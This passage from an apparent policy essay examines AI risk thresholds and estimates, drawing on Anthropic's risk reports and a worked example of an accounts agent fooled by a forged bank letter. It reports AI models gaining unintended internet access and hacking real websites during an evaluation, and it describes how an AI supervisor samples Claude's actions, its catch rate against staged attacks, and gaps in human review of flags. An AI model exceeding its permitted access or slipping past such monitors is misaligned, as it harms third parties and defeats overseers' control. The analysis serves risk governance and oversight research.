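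The report contains some of the numbers that an event tree would need. An AI supervisor checks at least 10% of the code edits and commands that Claude makes for more than 90% of employees. In one test, it caught 91% of 187 staged attacks. At those rates, a single harmful action would have about a 9% chance of being flagged (0.1 × 0.91), and the chance of flagging at least one of 20 independent harmful actions would be about 85%. The true coverage is higher, because the supervisor also reads the earlier actions in each session it checks.

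But a person may not notice a flag. The supervisor raises about 10,000 a week. A second AI model removes common types of false alarm, and a researcher reads summaries of the rest and about 20 full transcripts. Anthropic tested the supervisor but not the second model. Anyone filling in the tree would immediately find this step, which a reader of "very low but not negligible" could easily miss.

In August 2026, Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment (roughly, AI models acting against their developers' intentions) from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Readers can't tell from these ratings whether the risk rose by, say, a fifth or tenfold.

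The new report did set out its reasoning more formally. According to the blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, it divided the main misalignment risks into three types and treated each as a product:

risk = probability that the misalignment occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

This is close to the structure of SaferAI's models, but most of the factors are words such as "very unlikely" and "likely to be mitigated". One assessor might read "very unlikely" as 5% and another as 0.1%, and the results of multiplying the factors would then differ by a factor of 50.

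Anthropic also considers it unlikely that its models can misbehave without leaving traces, and acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were wrong. Because those claims share a cause of failure, multiplying the factors as though they were independent would understate the risk, as it did for the employee who read the same forged document as the accounts agent. The argument pointed to "very low", but Anthropic chose "low" because of the extra uncertainty.

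### Should anyone act on such numbers?

Stelling and colleagues argue that a company without a stated limit on risk still sets one implicitly when it decides which safeguards are enough, which leaves outsiders little to examine. A written limit also lets people see if the company later relaxes it. Stelling and colleagues want companies to state the limit as a probability and a severity, then use it to derive the test results they require. For example, once a model can do a dangerous task, attempts to get around its safeguards might have to fail more than 99% of the time. None of the 12 companies had set a safeguard threshold of that kind.

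Wisakanto and colleagues prefer bands to exact figures, and they want assessors to disclose their assumptions so that others can challenge them. Someone could hold either position without much confidence in the estimates. SaferAI advises against basing decisions on the exact results of its cyberattack models.

Anthropic's recent policy revisions give some support to the argument about visibility. The company issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, and one of them revised the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. Thezvi worries that the new wording covers only one route to such weapons, in which AI replaces scarce human experts, and expects AI companies to change a threshold when a model that seems harmless crosses it. Readers can make this criticism because both versions are public. If the only standard had been "acceptable risk", they would not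 have seen a change.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, agree that companies should set risk thresholds but would not yet base release decisions directly on them, because they consider the estimates too unreliable. Companies would instead use risk thresholds to help choose capability thresholds, which are easier to test, and base their decisions mostly on those. Risk thresholds could be used more directly if the estimates improve.

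*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) considers three ways to estimate a probability and argues that none of them works for human extinction by AI. No past event is similar enough to provide a base rate. There is no well-tested theory to calculate from, as astronomers have for asteroid impacts. People can still rely on judgement, but nobody can show skill at forecasting an event of this kind. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather see governments choose policies that make sense across a wide range of beliefs about the risk.

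Their argument is about extinction, and how far it applies to a narrower scenario depends on which steps have evidence. For the poisoned document, the company can test how often the agent believes a forged letter, and there are records of similar frauds. In Righetti's model of bioterrorism, the estimate of how many people would attempt an attack is mostly judgement, and dividing the scenario into steps doesn't fix that. If two steps are known to within a few per cent and the third could be anywhere in a hundredfold range, the product also has roughly a hundredfold range. Dividing the scenario does show which step the objection applies to, so people can argue about that step instead of accepting or rejecting the whole estimate.

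### One estimate and three ways to use it

Suppose the developer of the model behind the accounts agent is about to release a new version. In the scenario that worries the developer most, a forged letter gets into the shared directory of bank details and 5,000 companies each lose €200,000, a total of €1 billion. Its assessors are 90% sure that the yearly probability of this happening is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. The board has said it will accept a yearly probability of at most 1 in 10,000 for a loss of this size.

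The board could use the estimate to rank safeguards. Confirming every change of bank details by telephone would cut the probability by 90%, while a warning on the approval screen would halve it. Each costs €50,000 a year.

| True yearly probability | Expected loss per year | Saved by telephone check | Saved by warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | €10,000 | €9,000 | €5,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | €100,000 | €90,000 | €50,000 |
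| 1 in 1,000 | €1 million | €900,000 | €500,000 |

The telephone check is better than the warning in every row, so the board can rank the two without knowing the true probability. It is less clear whether the check is worth its price, because it pays for itself only if the probability is above about 1 in 18,000. The ranking would be less certain if the warning protected against a different scenario, since the board would then have to compare two uncertain probabilities.

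A **go/no-go rule** compares the estimate with the threshold, but the answer depends on which part of the range the board uses. The table assumes the same lognormal shape as in the earlier example of damage estimates:

| Figure that the board uses | Yearly probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Lower end | 1 in 100,000 | Release |
| Median | 1 in 10,000 | Release, with nothing to spare |
| Average | About 1 in 3,800 | Do not release |
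| Upper end | 1 in 1,000 | Do not release |

If the limit applies to the chance of the loss, the average is the right figure. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the true probability is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. The overall chance of the loss is then about 1 in 2,000, which is about half the higher figure and 50 times the lower one. A board that hasn't chosen a figure in advance can pick whichever row of the table gives the answer it wants.

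A **precautionary rule** might forbid the release until the upper end of the range is within the limit, so the board would say no for now. With the telephone check on every change, the range would fall to between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, which just passes. But if 5% of changes skipped the check, the upper end would rise to about 1 in 6,900 and the model would fail again.

An estimate that assumes a safeguard is always on can be wrong even if the safeguard works perfectly in tests, because safeguards are sometimes skipped. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap in filtering, which Anthropic disclosed in its August report. Its February report had listed such filters among the protections for its strongest models, and Anthropic has since downgraded its February verdict.

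Precaution has drawbacks too. While the developer waits, 5,000 companies keep using older software or human clerks, who also pay forged invoices. The rule also depends heavily on the upper end of the range, which is as much a matter of judgement as the middle. A developer who wants to release the model has a reason to ask for narrower ranges, and experts' ranges are often too narrow already.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung would have the board turn the limit into a test. Suppose the new version believes 20% of forged letters. For simplicity, assume that the yearly risk is proportional to this share:

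risk = c × share of forged letters that the agent believes

The assessors' range for the risk then implies that c lies between 0.00005 and 0.005. At the higher value, the agent could accept at most 2% of forged letters as genuine without breaking the limit, while at the lower value it could accept all of them. The board still has to deal with this uncertainty when it chooses the test threshold. But it can argue about the threshold once, before anyone knows how the next version will score, and then apply it by running a test.

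The developer could also release the new version to only 50 companies. The theft would then cost at most €10 million, whichever probability is right. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's advice because it makes sense across the whole range of probabilities. But it doesn't work for every harm. A developer who has let people download a model can't later limit how many of them use it, and an epidemic that starts with one user spreads beyond that user.

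### Whose risk the threshold covers

Suppose five developers sell equally capable models with similar safeguards, and together the models create a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of a catastrophe. If one developer withdrew its model, criminals would mostly switch to the other four, and the chance might fall by only 5%. Each developer could claim that its model adds just 1 in 20,000. All five would be below a threshold of 1 in 10,000, although the total risk is ten times the threshold.

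Stelling and colleagues criticise clauses in the 2025 frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic that allowed this kind of reasoning, because such clauses tie a company's standards to what its competitors do. Anthropic replies in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company no longer promises to meet its own recommendations for the industry regardless of what competitors do, but it does promise to analyse the absolute risk that remains for each threat model and to acknowledge when it thinks certain models pose significant absolute risks. It promises a comparison with competitors only if the industry-wide risk is high and it justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that its own models add little to that risk.

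Both arguments can be right. A single developer may have little power over the total risk, and a threshold that each company applies only to the risk it adds can't control that total. This is a reason for a regulator to set the limit.

### Who chooses, who estimates and who can check

Anthropic's own experts choose the threat models, make the assessments and draft the risk report. Colleagues criticise the draft, and outside experts usually do too. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. If the decision depends heavily on the argument about competitors, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must also approve the report.

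The choice of scenarios matters as much as the ratings. In the August report, Anthropic examined eight routes by which misaligned models could cause a catastrophe and argued that its list was sufficient, but thezvi disagrees. Preparing for eight listed dangers shows little about how a developer would handle a ninth, because the developer chose the list and built its defences around it. The list would be better evidence if someone else had written it and the developer had not seen it beforehand. Thezvi also doubts that Anthropic would notice a problem quickly. In one of its evaluations, models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites three times. The company found out only when it reviewed old records after an incident at OpenAI.

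Outside reviewers can disagree with a developer's conclusions if they see enough of the evidence. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, received non-public material about the February rating for automated research, but its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* still concluded that the report did not adequately support its verdict of "very low". This doesn't mean that METR thought the risk was high. Anthropic had also published a METR review alongside its pilot report, which rated misalignment risk as very low but not fully negligible (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025).

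Anthropic requires a full external review of a report only when the report covers a model that the company judges able to automate AI research or greatly speed it up and when the public version leaves out information that an outside researcher would need. The trust can ask for a review at other times, but according to thezvi it did not do so for the August report.

The rules for choosing reviewers are fairly strict. A reviewer may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, have a family member, partner or housemate who works there, or depend entirely on AI companies for income. The trust must approve the choice. Reviewers may publish their criticisms, apart from confidential details, but they cannot block a release. Anthropic publishes its risk reports every three to six months instead of with each new model, so the public may already be using a model when the review appears.

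Anthropic was nevertheless ahead of most of the industry on oversight. Of the 12 companies that Stelling and colleagues reviewed, only Anthropic described in detail an executive responsible for risk, and seven did not mention internal audits. Companies that sign the EU code must give independent evaluators free access to their released models, generally including a version with the fewest safeguards. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days.

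The company buying the accounts agent has less access than METR but a simpler problem. It can ask the vendor for the scenarios, the ranges and the evidence behind each step. It can then ask someone who earns nothing from the sale to estimate the same steps before seeing the vendor's figures. An insurer that would have to reimburse the stolen money would be a good choice.
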